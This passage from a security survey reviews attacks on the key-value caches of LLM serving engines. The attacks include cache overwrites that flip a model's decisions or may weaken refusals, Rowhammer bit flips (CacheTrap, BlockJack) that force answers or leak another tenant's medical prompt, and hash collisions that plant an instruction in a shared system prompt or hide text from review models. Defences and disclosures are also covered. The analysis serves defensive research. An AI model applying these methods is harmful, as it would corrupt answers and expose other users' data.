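*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) provides the best evidence that cached states can determine what a model decides. Li wanted to update one fact in a cached prompt without recomputing everything after it. In a typical test, the prompt contains a field with an order's status and a rule that lets an assistant cancel the order only if the status is "pending". If the status changes to "shipped", the assistant should refuse to cancel.

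When Li replaced only the field's keys and values with those for the new status, Llama-3.1-8B still made the old decision. It made the new decision when Li recomputed the states of all the tokens after the field. During prefill, those states had stored the conclusion drawn from the old status, and the model relied on them instead of the field itself. Li calls these stored conclusions "notes".

Li then left the field correct but replaced the cached states of the notes with states from a prompt that led to the opposite conclusion. The model followed the false notes and contradicted the field. In models from four families (Qwen3, Llama, Gemma and Mistral), this had almost as much effect as changing the prompt itself. Most of the effect came from a few positions, so an attacker wouldn't need to replace the states for a whole conversation.

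This goes further than History Swapping because the result was a specific decision, not just a new subject. However, the decisions had only two possible outcomes, and Li could compute the false notes by running the model on a prompt with the opposite conclusion. The models also answered without reasoning first. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning, it referred back to the field, and changing the field alone was enough to change the decision. Written reasoning might therefore help a model resist false notes.

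### Loss of refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a cache edit that removed those refusals would be a serious attack. None of the overwriting experiments above tested whether a cache edit can do this. Belitsky and colleagues tested reasoning and style, and Wang, Huang and colleagues explicitly excluded attempts to bypass refusals.

Related findings make such an attack plausible. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that safety-trained models complied with more harmful requests in all 24 settings when they answered from caches computed by a model with weakened refusals, but it did not test arbitrary writes to the cache. Refusals can also weaken when no attacker has access to the cache. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that compressing a KV cache to save memory makes a model easier to talk into harmful answers. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls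 of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering a model's internal vectors disturbs its refusals and makes it reject more harmless requests. The effect on refusals of deliberately editing a model's own cache remains unmeasured.

### Whether write access to the cache adds anything

One objection to all of these experiments is that anyone who can write to the cache could already change the prompt or the weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that History Swapping, Malicious Token Injection and *CacheTrap* (2025), which flips a single bit in the cache to trigger a chosen behaviour, all require system-level access.

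The objection is correct for an attacker who controls a serving worker and could simply rewrite the answers. Changing the prompt may also work better than editing the cache, as it did in Pustovit's coding test.

The objection that an attacker could change the model or prompt instead is weaker when the attacker can reach only the cache storage or the network that carries caches. Someone with credentials for a shared cache tier, for example, may be unable to touch the model or anyone's prompt. Ganesh and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind. *KVShareArena* (2026), a benchmark for cache reuse, notes that when one party writes a cache and another reads it, the reader cannot easily verify it. But the overwriting experiments provide no evidence that outsiders can get into such a store, because the researchers edited caches on their own machines. That evidence has to come from the code, configuration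 and exposure of real serving systems.

Some attackers may not need write access to the cache. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) describes an attacker who only chats with a system that saves the cached states of its own reasoning for later users. The attacker can't create or alter vectors directly, but can lead the system to store misleading ones. The attack relies on unsafe reuse, so it isn't evidence that overwriting is practical, but it shows that attackers don't always need to control the victim's prompt or the model's weights.

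A second reply to the objection is that tampering with the cache leaves the visible prompt clean. In the experiments, the researchers changed the output without changing the user's text. A prompt filter would find nothing, and an investigator who reran the logged prompt with a fresh cache would get a normal answer. Altered weights are easier to detect because an operator can compare the model file with a known good copy. The correct contents of a cache differ for every prompt, so the operator would have to recompute them or rely on a check made when the server first stored them. The answer may still reveal the attack if the change is obvious, as when an espresso guide turns to supernovae, but a slightly more formal tone is easy to miss.

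Cache tampering can also be selective, because a changed cache entry affects only the requests that load it. Changed weights affect everyone who uses the model, and Li found that editing weights to update one request's information spilled over into other requests and damaged unrelated decisions. The number of requests that load a changed cache entry depends on the entry. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* reports that 99% of cached blocks in one large provider's traffic were last reused within 97 seconds, but blocks that held system prompts stayed in use for up to 20 hours.

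The evidence for selectivity is incomplete because none of these researchers put an altered entry into a shared tier and counted how many other users' requests reused it. Selectivity also distinguishes cache tampering more clearly from weight tampering than from prompt tampering, since someone who can rewrite prompts can also choose their victims.

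## Experiments with memory faults in cached blocks and block tables

The researchers who overwrote whole stretches of cache gave themselves write access. An attacker who exploits a hardware fault could change far less, usually a single bit, but would not need any permission. The model would then read a wrong number if the bit belongs to a cached value, or the wrong block if it belongs to the block table.

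### Rowhammer and the BF16 number format

Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells. A Rowhammer attack rapidly accesses some rows to drain charge from cells in neighbouring rows, which can flip bits that the attacking program has no permission to change.

Rowhammer has worked on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade, but GPU attacks are recent. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first GPU bit flips, eight in total, on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory. The same tests produced no flips on a laptop's RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory, HBM. *GPUThor* (2026) describes an attack that causes up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier ones. It also defeats workstation GPUs' error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra stored bits to repair one flipped bit and detect two.

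ECC still makes an attack much more conspicuous. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* reports that on an A6000 with ECC enabled, the memory detected 94 errors for every one that went undetected. Some cloud providers leave ECC off because it takes up memory and reduces speed. The attack also requires customers who don't trust each other to share a GPU without hardware partitions between them. The A6000 and the smaller A4000 can meet all these conditions, but nobody has shown Rowhammer flips on a GPU with HBM.

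The effect of a flip depends on which bit changes. vLLM normally stores keys and values in the same number format as the model, which is often BF16. This format uses 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent that sets the number's size, and seven for a fraction that sets its precise value. For ordinary numbers,

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The number 1.0 has a fraction of zero and an exponent of 127, or 01111111 in binary. Single flips change it as follows:

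| Bit flipped | Part of the number | 1.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest fraction bit | 1.0078 |
| 6 | Top fraction bit | 1.5 |
| 7 | Lowest exponent bit | 0.5 |
| 14 | Top exponent bit | infinity |
| 15 | Sign | −1.0 |

Flipping bit 14 of a BF16 value with magnitude at least 1 and less than 2 changes its exponent to 255, which the format reserves for infinity and NaN (not a number). A smaller value such as 0.3 would become about 10^38, which is finite but still overwhelms every other value in the attention sum.

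### Single flips in a shared block

Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated such flips in vLLM. They gave Qwen3-8B a system prompt followed by users' questions from a public collection of conversations. The system prompt was about 103 tokens long and filled six shared KV blocks and part of a seventh. In each trial they recorded the model's answers, flipped one bit of a randomly chosen value in the six full blocks, and ran the same questions again. Sixty trials without a flip reproduced every answer exactly, so any change in the main experiment came from the flip.

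They tested all 16 bit positions with between 2 and 32 simultaneous requests. The 2,400 trials fell into four classes:

| Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| No answer changed | 325 |
| Some answers changed | 1,797 |
| Every answer changed, but the text stayed coherent | 102 |
| Every answer changed and the text collapsed | 176 |

Collapsed text was incoherent or repeated itself. Bit 14 caused 127 of the 176 collapses, and bits 12 and 13 caused 24 each. The other 13 positions, which Yamamoto and Matsuura describe as producing silent changes, caused only one collapse in 1,950 trials. In one answer, a request for an atom with a name such as "Hydrogen" or "Helium" became one for "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen", which would give a reader no reason to suspect a fault.

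Flipping the lowest fraction bit alters a value by less than 1%, yet it changed about 20% of the answers. Flipping the sign changed 46%, and flipping bit 14 changed 92%. These rates did not clearly change with the number of simultaneous requests, so a busier server would produce more altered answers in total.

The damage affected only requests that shared the corrupted prefix. In another 120 trials, the researchers ran two groups of requests with different system prompts and flipped a bit in the first group's blocks. Every answer in the second group matched its original. An operator who checks a sample of traffic from many applications could therefore easily miss the fault.

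The damage also lasted as long as the researchers watched. They made 240 runs on Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model of similar size, each with one bit flip followed by 100 requests. The rate of altered answers didn't decline over these 24,000 requests, as expected, since every request reads the same damaged copy. But each run stopped at 100 requests, and the block was still in the cache at every check. On a real server, the damage would end when vLLM evicted the block.

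### Altered wording is not chosen wording

The researchers could not use any of these flips to control what the model wrote. They could choose the bit position, but the affected value and the resulting change in the text were random. Many changes were also harmless, since a differently worded answer can be just as correct.

The same two researchers measured the harm in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*. They flipped the top fraction bit or the sign bit of 30 cached values and counted how many previously correct answers became wrong. For the top fraction bit, the results were:

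| Task | Answers changed | Answers made wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

Programs and worked solutions can change in many ways without becoming wrong. A trivia answer is only a few words long, so a flip rarely changes it, but when one does, it often produces a different answer. The 59% is somewhat too high because the automatic scoring rejected some correct answers with unusual wording. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they got 47%.

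Some of this harm is hard to tell apart from a server's normal variation. Changing which requests ran together, with no flip, made 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a flip. For programming, regrouping the requests changed 11% of the answers but made none wrong.

The flips mostly affected questions that the model was already unsure about. The researchers had the model answer each question 16 times with some randomness and marked the questions it sometimes got wrong. On the trivia task, these were 11% of the questions, but they accounted for all the harm. An attacker therefore can't pick a well-known fact and expect a flip to make the model get it wrong.

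In a test of refusals, the model acted as a software company's support assistant, with a system prompt that told it not to give medical advice. After 11 of the 30 flips, the model refused but then added a medical claim, for example that a stiff neck might come from a pillow. All of these cases involved only two of the 100 requests. The instruction came from the operator's prompt, so the test provides little evidence about refusals that a model learns in safety training.

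*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), which studied random faults rather than attacks, also found modest average damage. Single flips in the KV cache lowered three models' scores on school science questions by 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points. Faults in the models' weights during prefill lowered scores on the same questions by 1.3 to 1.5 points. The damage varied widely between layers, however. In one model, accuracy was 82.5% with faults in layer 8 and 73.3% with faults in layer 9.

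Yamamoto and Matsuura's severity rating reflects the attacker's lack of control. They first scored the flaw at 1.8 on a standard scale from 0 to 10. They later corrected this to 5.3 because an attacker can cause the flip from software, without physical access, and because a flip of bit 14 can make the service useless for everyone who shares the prompt. They left the rating for harm to the content of answers at "low". Without the flips that collapse the text, the score would be 2.5. On these results, an attacker with one random flip can disrupt a service much more easily than mislead a particular user.

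### A checksum for cached blocks

Because the corrupted answers look like ordinary mistakes, Yamamoto and Matsuura propose checking the blocks instead of the generated text. Their addition to vLLM, about 100 lines of code, computes a checksum (a short fingerprint of the data) when a shared block is complete and again before each new request reuses it. If the two checksums differ, the engine discards the block and rebuilds it from the prompt.

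The check caught all 120 flips in the test and raised no false alarms, including in 3,000 requests without a flip. This kind of checksum suits random faults, but detecting tampering by an attacker who could replace both the block and its checksum would require a tag that depends on a secret key.

The processor checks the block when it schedules the request, but the GPU reads the block slightly later, so the check misses any flip in that gap. A similar gap occurs just after vLLM registers a new block, because vLLM computes the first checksum only once the GPU has finished writing. A flip in the first gap affects at most one batch of requests, since the next check finds it. Without the checksum, the flip could affect every request until vLLM evicts the block.

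The speed test showed no measurable slowdown, but it ran under favourable conditions, with one request at a time on a computer whose processor and GPU share memory. On a GPU with its own memory, each check of a Qwen3-8B block would require copying about 2.25 MiB to the processor, and a long prompt has many blocks.

On 8 April 2026, Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the weakness to vLLM's maintainers and offered their patch. The maintainers declined it because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. That view had some basis, because the researchers had simulated every flip and nobody had shown a physical flip in a long-lived shared block.

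### CacheTrap and forced answers

A deliberately placed bit flip can give an attacker more control than a random one. In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian and colleagues looked for single bits that, when flipped, would force a model to give a chosen answer on multiple-choice tasks. They assumed that the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its exact weights, because the operator has fine-tuned a public model and kept the result secret.

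The search runs on the public version. It first finds the layers that most change the spread of the model's internal numbers, then looks in those layers for cached values that are consistently large. It flips a bit in each candidate value and records which answer the model gives. Al Nahian and colleagues concentrate on the last token of the cached text because the next step relies heavily on it. The attack became less reliable as they moved the flip to earlier tokens.

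They tried the chosen bit flips on five models, each fine-tuned for four tasks. For every possible answer, they found a flip that made the model give that answer at least 97% of the time, and usually 100%, regardless of the question. They needed only a public model and a hundred sample questions to find the flips, without access to the operator's own data. The flips still worked after fine-tuning because the same cached values remained large.

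Each flip did control the model's output, but only by forcing the same answer to every question in tasks with four to six possible answers. In free text, a flip in a top exponent bit usually causes the collapse that Yamamoto and Matsuura observed. A model stuck on one token can't write a letter, but it can still give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question if that token is "B". The near-perfect success rates therefore don't show that one flip could insert a believable false sentence.

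The flip also affects only one request, since it targets the cache of a single prompt. The attacker has to find that short-lived cache, flip the right bit at the right moment, and repeat the process for each new victim. A flip in the cache of a shared system prompt would affect many users, but Al Nahian and colleagues did not attack shared prompts.

It is unclear whether they carried out the attack physically. The paper reports that they flipped the required bit on an A6000 and forced the chosen answer every time, but it describes that bit as both bit 15 and the top exponent bit. In FP16, the 16-bit format it uses, bit 15 is the sign and the top exponent bit is bit 14. The paper gives an exact location for only one repeatable flip, in the lowest bit of a byte, which is part of the fraction rather than the sign or exponent. Wang and colleagues credit the project only with reproducing the *GPUHammer*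 test, while Yamamoto and Matsuura accept that it demonstrated the whole attack.

### BlockJack: reading another tenant's block

BlockJack, an attack by Wang and colleagues, changes the block table rather than the cached numbers. In the earlier example, entry 2 of a request's row contained 901, so attention read physical block 901. Flipping one bit can turn 901 into 903. If block 903 belongs to another customer, the model reads 16 tokens' worth of that customer's states as if they were part of the request.

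A flipped block number makes the model read intact states that it computed from somebody's prompt, whereas a flipped value in a cached block creates a disturbance that no text would have produced. If an attacker wrote that prompt, they have chosen what the victim's model will read. The effect resembles History Swapping, but the attacker needs to change only a few bytes in the block table instead of megabytes of cache.

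The attack works in two directions, depending on whose row changes:

- **Disclosure.** The fault changes the attacker's row, so the attacker's request reads the victim's block. In one example, the victim asked about treatment for stage 2 lung cancer and the attacker asked about flu. The attacker's answer opened with sympathy for a lung cancer diagnosis and went on to surgery and chemotherapy.
- **Alteration.** The fault changes the victim's row, so the victim's request reads the attacker's block. A victim described crushing chest pain, a numb left arm and cold sweats, and the attacker described mild chest pain after food and stress. The normal answer told the victim to seek immediate help for a possible heart attack. The altered one suggested that the pain might come from food and stress and advised seeing a health professional.

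Wang and colleagues first simulated the faults on a GPU by overwriting table entries in software. Changing one entry revealed the victim's diagnosis in all seven models they tested, which came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families and had 1 to 9 billion parameters. This shows that the attack can work on each model, but it doesn't measure how often it succeeds. The attack failed with some choices of block. When the attacker's request read a block of formatting text instead of the diagnosis, the model answered only "I".

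They reproduced both directions on SGLang and on Sonar, an engine based on vLLM. SGLang keeps a separate table entry for each token. With one of its attention programs, changing one entry still redirected 16 tokens, because that program looks up only the first token of each group. Another program looks up every token, so redirecting the whole block took 16 changes, though eight were enough to reveal the diagnosis.

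The attacker must also know which block number to target. A newly started vLLM server assigns block numbers in order, and the attacker can shift the sequence by sending extra requests. Once the server has used every block at least once, the attacker can no longer work out the victim's block number this way, and a changed block table entry may point to another user's block or to nothing useful. The most predictable target is therefore a service that starts a new server when a request arrives.

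### The medical benchmark

To measure alteration, Wang and colleagues built 248 scenarios from messages that real patients sent to an online medical service. In the main test, the attacker asked about the same complaint as the victim but gave it a harmless cause. The researchers then made the victim's request read the block with the attacker's symptoms and compared the new answer with the original.

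They counted a covert downgrade when the new answer recommended less urgent care and still seemed to fit the victim's question. Across the seven tested models and the five language models that acted as judges, the rate of covert downgrades ranged from 5.2% to 41.1%.

The choice of judge accounts for much of this range. For Llama-3.2-1B, one judge found covert downgrades in 5.2% of scenarios and another in 31.9%. The judges agreed more on how the models ranked, and all five placed both Gemma models among the three most affected. Most downgrades were one step on a four-level scale from "benign" to "emergency".

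Before the experiment, the researchers tested whether each judge could spot an answer that did not belong to a question. The judges caught 89% to 99% of the mismatches and wrongly rejected 1% to 9% of the genuine pairs. But the mismatched answers came from patients with a different complaint, whereas the attack usually keeps the complaint and changes its severity. The test also didn't cover the judges' urgency ratings, which no doctors checked. The experiment's percentages are better evidence that such downgrades happen than of how often patients would receive dangerous advice.

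Two variations help to explain the effect. When the attacker asked about a different, harmless complaint, answers became less urgent about as often as before, but the judges found that they fitted the victim's question less well. When the attacker asked about the same complaint but described a somewhat more serious case, downgrades fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, so the attacker's text does influence the advice. However, some of the harm may come from losing the victim's own symptoms, since the unrelated complaint also lowered the urgency. Replacing the block with neutral text would have separated the two causes, but the benchmark has no such test.

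### Physical faults in the block table

Wang and colleagues also carried out BlockJack with real Rowhammer flips, on a desktop computer with memory they knew was susceptible. They ran 20 campaigns of up to 90 minutes each. Disclosure succeeded in 3 of 10 and alteration in 8 of 10. Success meant that expected text appeared in the answer, not that the model gave worse medical advice.

The researchers hammered the memory 142 times while a redirect was possible. In 70 cases the table entry changed to exactly the planned block number, and in 60 of those the expected text appeared. vLLM accepted the wrong numbers without reporting an error. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because the flips were subject to the limits of real hardware. Most flips are useless for the attack because the server had only 512 blocks, so changing a high bit would have made the entry point outside the pool.

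Several aids made the attack easier than it would be for an outsider:

- A kernel module, which runs with full control of the operating system, placed the block table on the vulnerable piece of memory. A method that worked without the module succeeded in only 36 of 302 attempts. Each attempt took several minutes, and each failure meant restarting the server.
- The researchers paused the engine while they hammered, typically for about 15 seconds, because its own memory traffic slowed the attack. Users of a live service would notice such pauses.
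- The server ran Llama-3.2-1B, a model with one billion parameters, on an ordinary processor. The block table was therefore in the computer's main memory, where Rowhammer techniques are more mature.
- They started the server themselves and sent the victim's requests as well as the attacker's, so they controlled the order in which it assigned blocks.

The experiment shows that a physical fault in the block table can affect a user's answer, but not that a customer of a cloud service could cause that fault unaided. Wang and colleagues leave a complete attack on a block table in GPU memory to future work.

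### Assignment validation and vLLM's two responses

A checksum can't catch BlockJack because the redirected block is intact. A cache salt doesn't help either, because the fault changes the table after the engine has looked up the prompt.

The remedy is assignment validation. The scheduler already decides which blocks each request may use, and the engine keeps a separate record of those decisions in main memory. Before using a table entry to read or write cached states, the engine compares the entry with the record and rejects the entry if they differ. In the example, the record would still contain 901, so the engine would not read block 903.

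vLLM and Sonar have each proposed a patch that does this. Wang and colleagues reviewed both and found that they blocked the corrupted entries in their tests and left normal requests alone. The comparison takes time during inference, though the paper gives no figure for the slowdown. Operators can also give each tenant a separate server, so that a wrong number can only lead to another of the tenant's own blocks, but tenants then lose the savings from sharing.

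vLLM's maintainers treated this report very differently from the one in April. Wang and colleagues contacted them on 15 September 2026, and a week later they confirmed the problem as a vulnerability. Sonar's maintainer heard on 24 September and independently reproduced the attack on 10 November. SGLang's maintainers received the report on the same day as vLLM's, but the paper mentions no patch from them.

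Both reports assume an attacker who shares hardware with the victim and can flip bits in its memory, a scenario that vLLM's maintainers had called implausible. Neither paper explains why the maintainers accepted it the second time. One likely reason is that BlockJack was demonstrated with physical flips and could expose one customer's medical details to another, while the April report used simulated faults that changed answers unpredictably. The fix for BlockJack also takes much less computation, since it compares a four-byte block number instead of computing a checksum over 2.25 MiB. But this fix, assignment validation, checks only which block a request reads and not the block's contents, so it would not detect the flips that Yamamoto and Matsuura reported in April.

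## Experiments with colliding cache keys

The attacks described so far needed write access to the cache or a hardware fault. An attacker who can find a hash collision, in which two different pieces of text get the same cache key, only has to send an ordinary prompt.

In the earlier example of two prompts about Paris, the second block was "travel guide . Name". Suppose an attacker finds other text that produces the same key as that block and sends it first. vLLM computes states from the attacker's text and stores them under the key. When a user later sends the genuine prompt, vLLM finds the entry for that key and loads the attacker's states without comparing the tokens.

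The defences against memory faults don't catch key collisions. A checksum passes because the stored bytes are exactly what the engine wrote, and assignment validation passes because the scheduler itself assigned the wrong block.

A collision can also affect later blocks, because each block's key depends on the key before it. If two blocks share a key and the same text follows both, all the later keys match too. For this genuine text, the engine may then load states that it computed with the attacker's block in front.

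A collision gives the attacker control over part of the context but not over the answer, because the user's question still follows the loaded states and the model computes its queries from that question. Wu and colleagues point out that the output differs from what the model would have written for either the attacker's prompt or the user's.

### Fast hashes and cryptographic hashes

Some hash functions make collisions much harder to find than others. Fast hashes, such as xxHash and Python's built-in hash, spread ordinary data evenly over a table with little computation, but they were not designed to resist attackers. Their arithmetic is simple enough to reverse, so an attacker can work back from a chosen key to an input that produces it instead of guessing.

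Attackers have no known method much better than trial and error against cryptographic hashes such as SHA-256. SHA-256 has a 256-bit output, so finding any two inputs that collide takes about 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) computations, and matching one particular key takes about 2^255.

vLLM originally used Python's built-in hash for its chain of keys. The first block has no previous key, so vLLM used None, Python's placeholder for a missing value.

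Python mixes a random value into the hashes of strings each time a program starts, but not into the hashes of integers. vLLM represents tokens as integers, so only the hash of None could make the keys vary. Up to Python 3.11, that hash depended on None's address in memory, which the operating system normally randomises. Python 3.12 replaced it with a constant to make programs more reproducible. As a result, every vLLM server running on Python 3.12 computed the same keys for the same tokens, and an attacker could find collisions on their own computer before sending any requests.

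### Which engines used fast hashes

Wu and colleagues surveyed the serving software in use at the time. Seven of the systems had prefix caches for text:

| Software | Hash for text prefixes | Listed as open to collisions |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Python's built-in hash | yes |
| LMDeploy | Python's built-in hash | yes |
| AIBrix | xxHash | yes |
| Text Generation Inference | xxHash | yes |
| rtp-llm | Jenkins hash | yes |
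| TensorRT-LLM | Similar to FNV, a fast hash | no |
| SGLang | None, compares tokens | no |

The paper tests prefix collisions only on vLLM. The maintainers of LMDeploy, AIBrix and rtp-llm confirmed the reports they received, but the entry for Text Generation Inference is based only on the type of hash it uses. The paper doesn't explain why TensorRT-LLM is safe despite using a fast hash.

A collision may also do less harm in some of these systems than in others. *CVE-2025-1953* (2025), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, places the AIBrix flaw in the gateway's index of cached prefixes. The gateway chooses which server handles a request, so a collision there might only send the request to a server that doesn't hold its prefix.

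### Replacing part of a system prompt

For the main experiment, Wu and colleagues ran the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with vLLM 0.6.4 on their own machine. They copied the structure of the system prompt that xAI publishes for its chatbot Grok 3. After 57 blocks of instructions, this prompt has a block that gives the current date.

To replace the date block, the researchers wrote one that contained a false statement about the name of a common software package. They then searched for a version with the same key as the genuine block. The search took about 30 minutes on two processor cores and would cost about $0.05 on Amazon's cloud. After they sent the colliding prompt, every request with the genuine prompt loaded the false block, and the model's later output changed.

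The 100% success rate is for cache lookups. A collision that works once should work every time the false block is in the cache, because the two keys are identical. The paper gives no figure for how often the model went on to recommend the wrong package. That probably depends on the question, since the false statement takes up one block in a prompt of more than 900 tokens and is irrelevant to most subjects.

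The experiment shows that the attacker can choose the content of the false block. The block contained a readable instruction, which the model processed as part of the operator's prompt. A random bit flip doesn't give an attacker this control. BlockJack does, but it requires a fault in the server's memory at the right moment.

Collisions can also hide content from automated review, because the reviewing model may load cached states computed from harmless text instead of from the text it should check.

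### Why the genuine prompt usually wins

An attacker has to store the false block before anyone stores the genuine one. If the genuine block is already in the cache, the attacker's colliding prompt gets a cache hit, and the engine loads the genuine states instead of computing the false ones.

A popular system prompt is the most valuable target because many people load it. But frequent use also keeps its genuine blocks in the cache, since vLLM evicts the least recently used blocks first.

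System prompts that include the date give attackers a chance to plant a false block before the genuine one is cached. According to Wu and colleagues, Grok, Kimi, Qwen and OpenAI's chat service all use such prompts. When the date changes at midnight, the block containing it gets a new key, and the cache has no entry for that key yet. An attacker who knows the prompt can compute the new key in advance and send the colliding text a few minutes before midnight. The first user of the new day then loads the false block, and frequent use keeps it in the cache, as it did the genuine block the day before.

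Wu and colleagues conclude that the false block would reach all users for the next 24 hours, but this is true only if all users share one cache. A large service runs many engines, each with its own GPU memory, and the attacker would have to get the false block into each of them. The attack also ends early if an engine restarts or evicts the block.

The attacker must know the exact system prompt and share a cache with that prompt's users, for example through an interface that serves several applications from one engine. Per-customer rate limits would make the timing harder. Wu and colleagues did not attack any live service, and they note that the hash functions of closed services such as OpenAI's are unknown. The use of dated prompts on the four platforms is evidence that the practice is common, but it does not show that those platforms were vulnerable.

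### A low severity score

vLLM's maintainers had published an advisory on this weakness in February 2025, a year before Wu and colleagues presented their paper. OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, reproduces it. The flaw's official number is CVE-2025-25183. It affects all versions before 0.7.2, including the one in the experiment, and its severity score is 2.6 out of 10, which counts as low.

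Wu and colleagues take cache poisoning much more seriously, calling it a critical threat to the integrity of information. They put the cost of each attack in their paper at no more than $1, including attacks on semantic caches, which store whole answers rather than KV states. They also report that their findings received three CVE numbers but do not list them, so it is unclear whether CVE-2025-25183 is one of them.

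Red Hat's page on the flaw, *CVE-2025-25183*, lists the ratings behind the score. The attack works over a network and needs only an ordinary account, which raises the score. The attack's complexity, its need for some action by a victim, and its low effect on integrity lower the score.

The complexity rating is still reasonable after the experiment because it is difficult to learn the exact prompt, share a cache with its users and store the false block first. The computation takes only half an hour on two processor cores. The victim only has to use the service normally, so that rating offers little reassurance.

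The "low" integrity rating is the hardest to defend, because the experiment put a chosen instruction into a system prompt that many people might share. "Low" would suit a collision that only garbles a few answers. Changing it to "high" would raise the score from 2.6 to 4.8, which counts as medium. The higher score seems closer to the actual risk for a vLLM server with a public, dated system prompt and an interface open to strangers, while 2.6 seems fair for a company that serves only its own staff with a private prompt.

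### Random starting values

The fix in version 0.7.2 was a small code change that started the chain from the string "None" instead of the object None (vLLM, 2025). Python randomises string hashes, so the keys now changed every time the server restarted, and an attacker could no longer prepare a collision in advance.

An attacker could still send prompts at random and hope that one matched something in the cache. Wu and colleagues estimate the cost of this for a 64-bit hash and a cache of 50,000 messages of 400 tokens each. Each message has 25 blocks, so the cache holds 1.25 million keys, and each new message gives 25 chances of a match. The expected number of messages is

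2^64 / (25 × 1,250,000) ≈ 5.9 × 10^11

or about 2^39. They round this up to 2^40 and put the cost at about $88 million. The maintainers' advisory gives a similar figure of one chance collision per trillion requests, for messages of 300 tokens.

Both estimates treat the hash output as random, which is sensible for accidental collisions. An attacker might do better, because a fast hash is not designed to keep its starting value secret, and someone who worked out that value from the server's behaviour could calculate collisions again. However, a random match would hit an arbitrary block, and an attacker usually wants a particular one.

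Random starting values add no computing time, but they make it harder to share caches between machines. Two servers with different starting values give the same text different keys, so neither can identify the other's blocks. In *Use deterministic hashing for KV events always*, PeaBrane asked vLLM's developers for consistent keys because Nvidia's Dynamo relies on every engine using the same keys.

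One solution is to give all the machines in a cluster the same secret starting value. Wu and colleagues recommend this, as did kexinoh (2025), who reported in *Vllm aibrix 0.2.0 prefix cache reuse* that AIBrix used xxHash with a fixed, publicly known seed. The flaw's official score was also 2.6, and AIBrix fixed it in version 0.3.0.

### SHA-256 and its cost

vLLM's developers eventually chose a different solution, a hash that stays safe even when the attacker can compute every key. The change took several releases:

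| vLLM version | Start of the chain | Default hash |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0.7.2, on Python 3.12 | Constant | Python's built-in hash |
| 0.7.2 | Random | Python's built-in hash |
| 0.8.3 | Random | Python's built-in hash, with SHA-256 as an option |
| 0.11 | Random | SHA-256 |
| 0.29.0 | Constant | SHA-256 |

According to the release notes for *v0.29.0*, the constant start lets operators share caches between machines without setting a common seed. vLLM's keys are therefore predictable again by default, and only the strength of SHA-256 prevents collisions. This is ample protection, since finding any collision would take an attacker about 2^128 computations.

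vLLM still offers a 128-bit version of xxHash for speed, though its documentation warns that collisions could leak private information between tenants. An operator who chooses xxHash and keeps the constant starting value restores the combination of a fast hash and predictable keys that made the original attack possible. The longer output makes random collisions far less likely, but xxHash is still not a cryptographic hash. Wu and colleagues did not test this setup.

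The speed gained by avoiding SHA-256 is small. *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a proposal on vLLM's discussion forum, compares the time needed to hash 50,000 tokens:

| Processor | Python's built-in hash | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple M2 | 0.68 ms | 3.58 ms |
| Intel Xeon | 1.53 ms | 7.78 ms |

SHA-256 took about five times as long in these tests, while Wu and colleagues reported a tenfold difference. Either way, SHA-256 adds only a few milliseconds for a very long prompt, a tiny part of the wait for the first token.

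### Images with the same bytes

Even a strong hash produces collisions if the software gives it the same bytes for two different inputs. vLLM used the cryptographic hash BLAKE3 for images but hashed only the raw pixel data, leaving out the width, height and colour palette, according to the advisory reproduced in Corgea's *vLLM has a Weakness in MultiModalHasher Image Hashing Implementation*. Two images that looked quite different could therefore have the same hash. Since the image's hash is part of the cache key, a prompt containing one image could load states computed from the other.

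The remedy is to serialise images so that different images always give different bytes. vLLM now converts images to a standard colour format and includes their dimensions, and TensorRT-LLM later adopted the same method. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-46722* (2025), the flaw scored 4.2 and vLLM patched it in version 0.9.0. The score includes no effect on integrity, which is odd because Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* says the flaw lets an attacker poison the cache.

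SGLang, which doesn't hash text prefixes, had a similar problem with images. It represents each image in the prompt by a placeholder token based on the image's hash, so its tree can't distinguish two images with the same hash. SGLang computed a SHA-256 hash, then reduced it to one of 2^30 possible values. With so few values, an attacker needs about 33,000 images (2^15) to find two that collide, and about a billion attempts to match a particular image. A later version kept 64 bits of the hash, but Wu and colleagues still produced a collision. For images already in GPU memory, SGLang used a simplified xxHash, which an attacker can reverse directly.

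### Defaults in other software

vLLM's move to SHA-256 doesn't automatically protect the software around it. The configuration guide for LMCache, which stores caches outside the engine, lists "builtin" as the default hash for prefix caching. If this means Python's built-in hash, an operator could run vLLM with SHA-256 and still use a fast hash for the shared tier, where one false entry could reach many workers. None of these studies tested a collision against LMCache, and whether one is practical would also depend on how LMCache chooses the starting value for its hashes.

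AIBrix now uses a random seed. Wu and colleagues mention no completed fix for LMDeploy or rtp-llm, but they report that the maintainers of both confirmed the flaw.

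## Experiments with cached text reused in a new context

Position-independent reuse can let an attacker influence an answer even when every cache key is correct. The server looks up a passage by its own words and ignores the words before it, so the attacker doesn't need two different texts that share a key. The passage is identical in the attacker's prompt and the user's prompt, but its cached states differ between the two.

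### Traces of earlier text

A token's key and value depend on the text before it, and deleting that text from the cache afterwards doesn't change them. Li used false notes to show that a model may follow a conclusion stored in such keys and values even when the prompt contradicts it.

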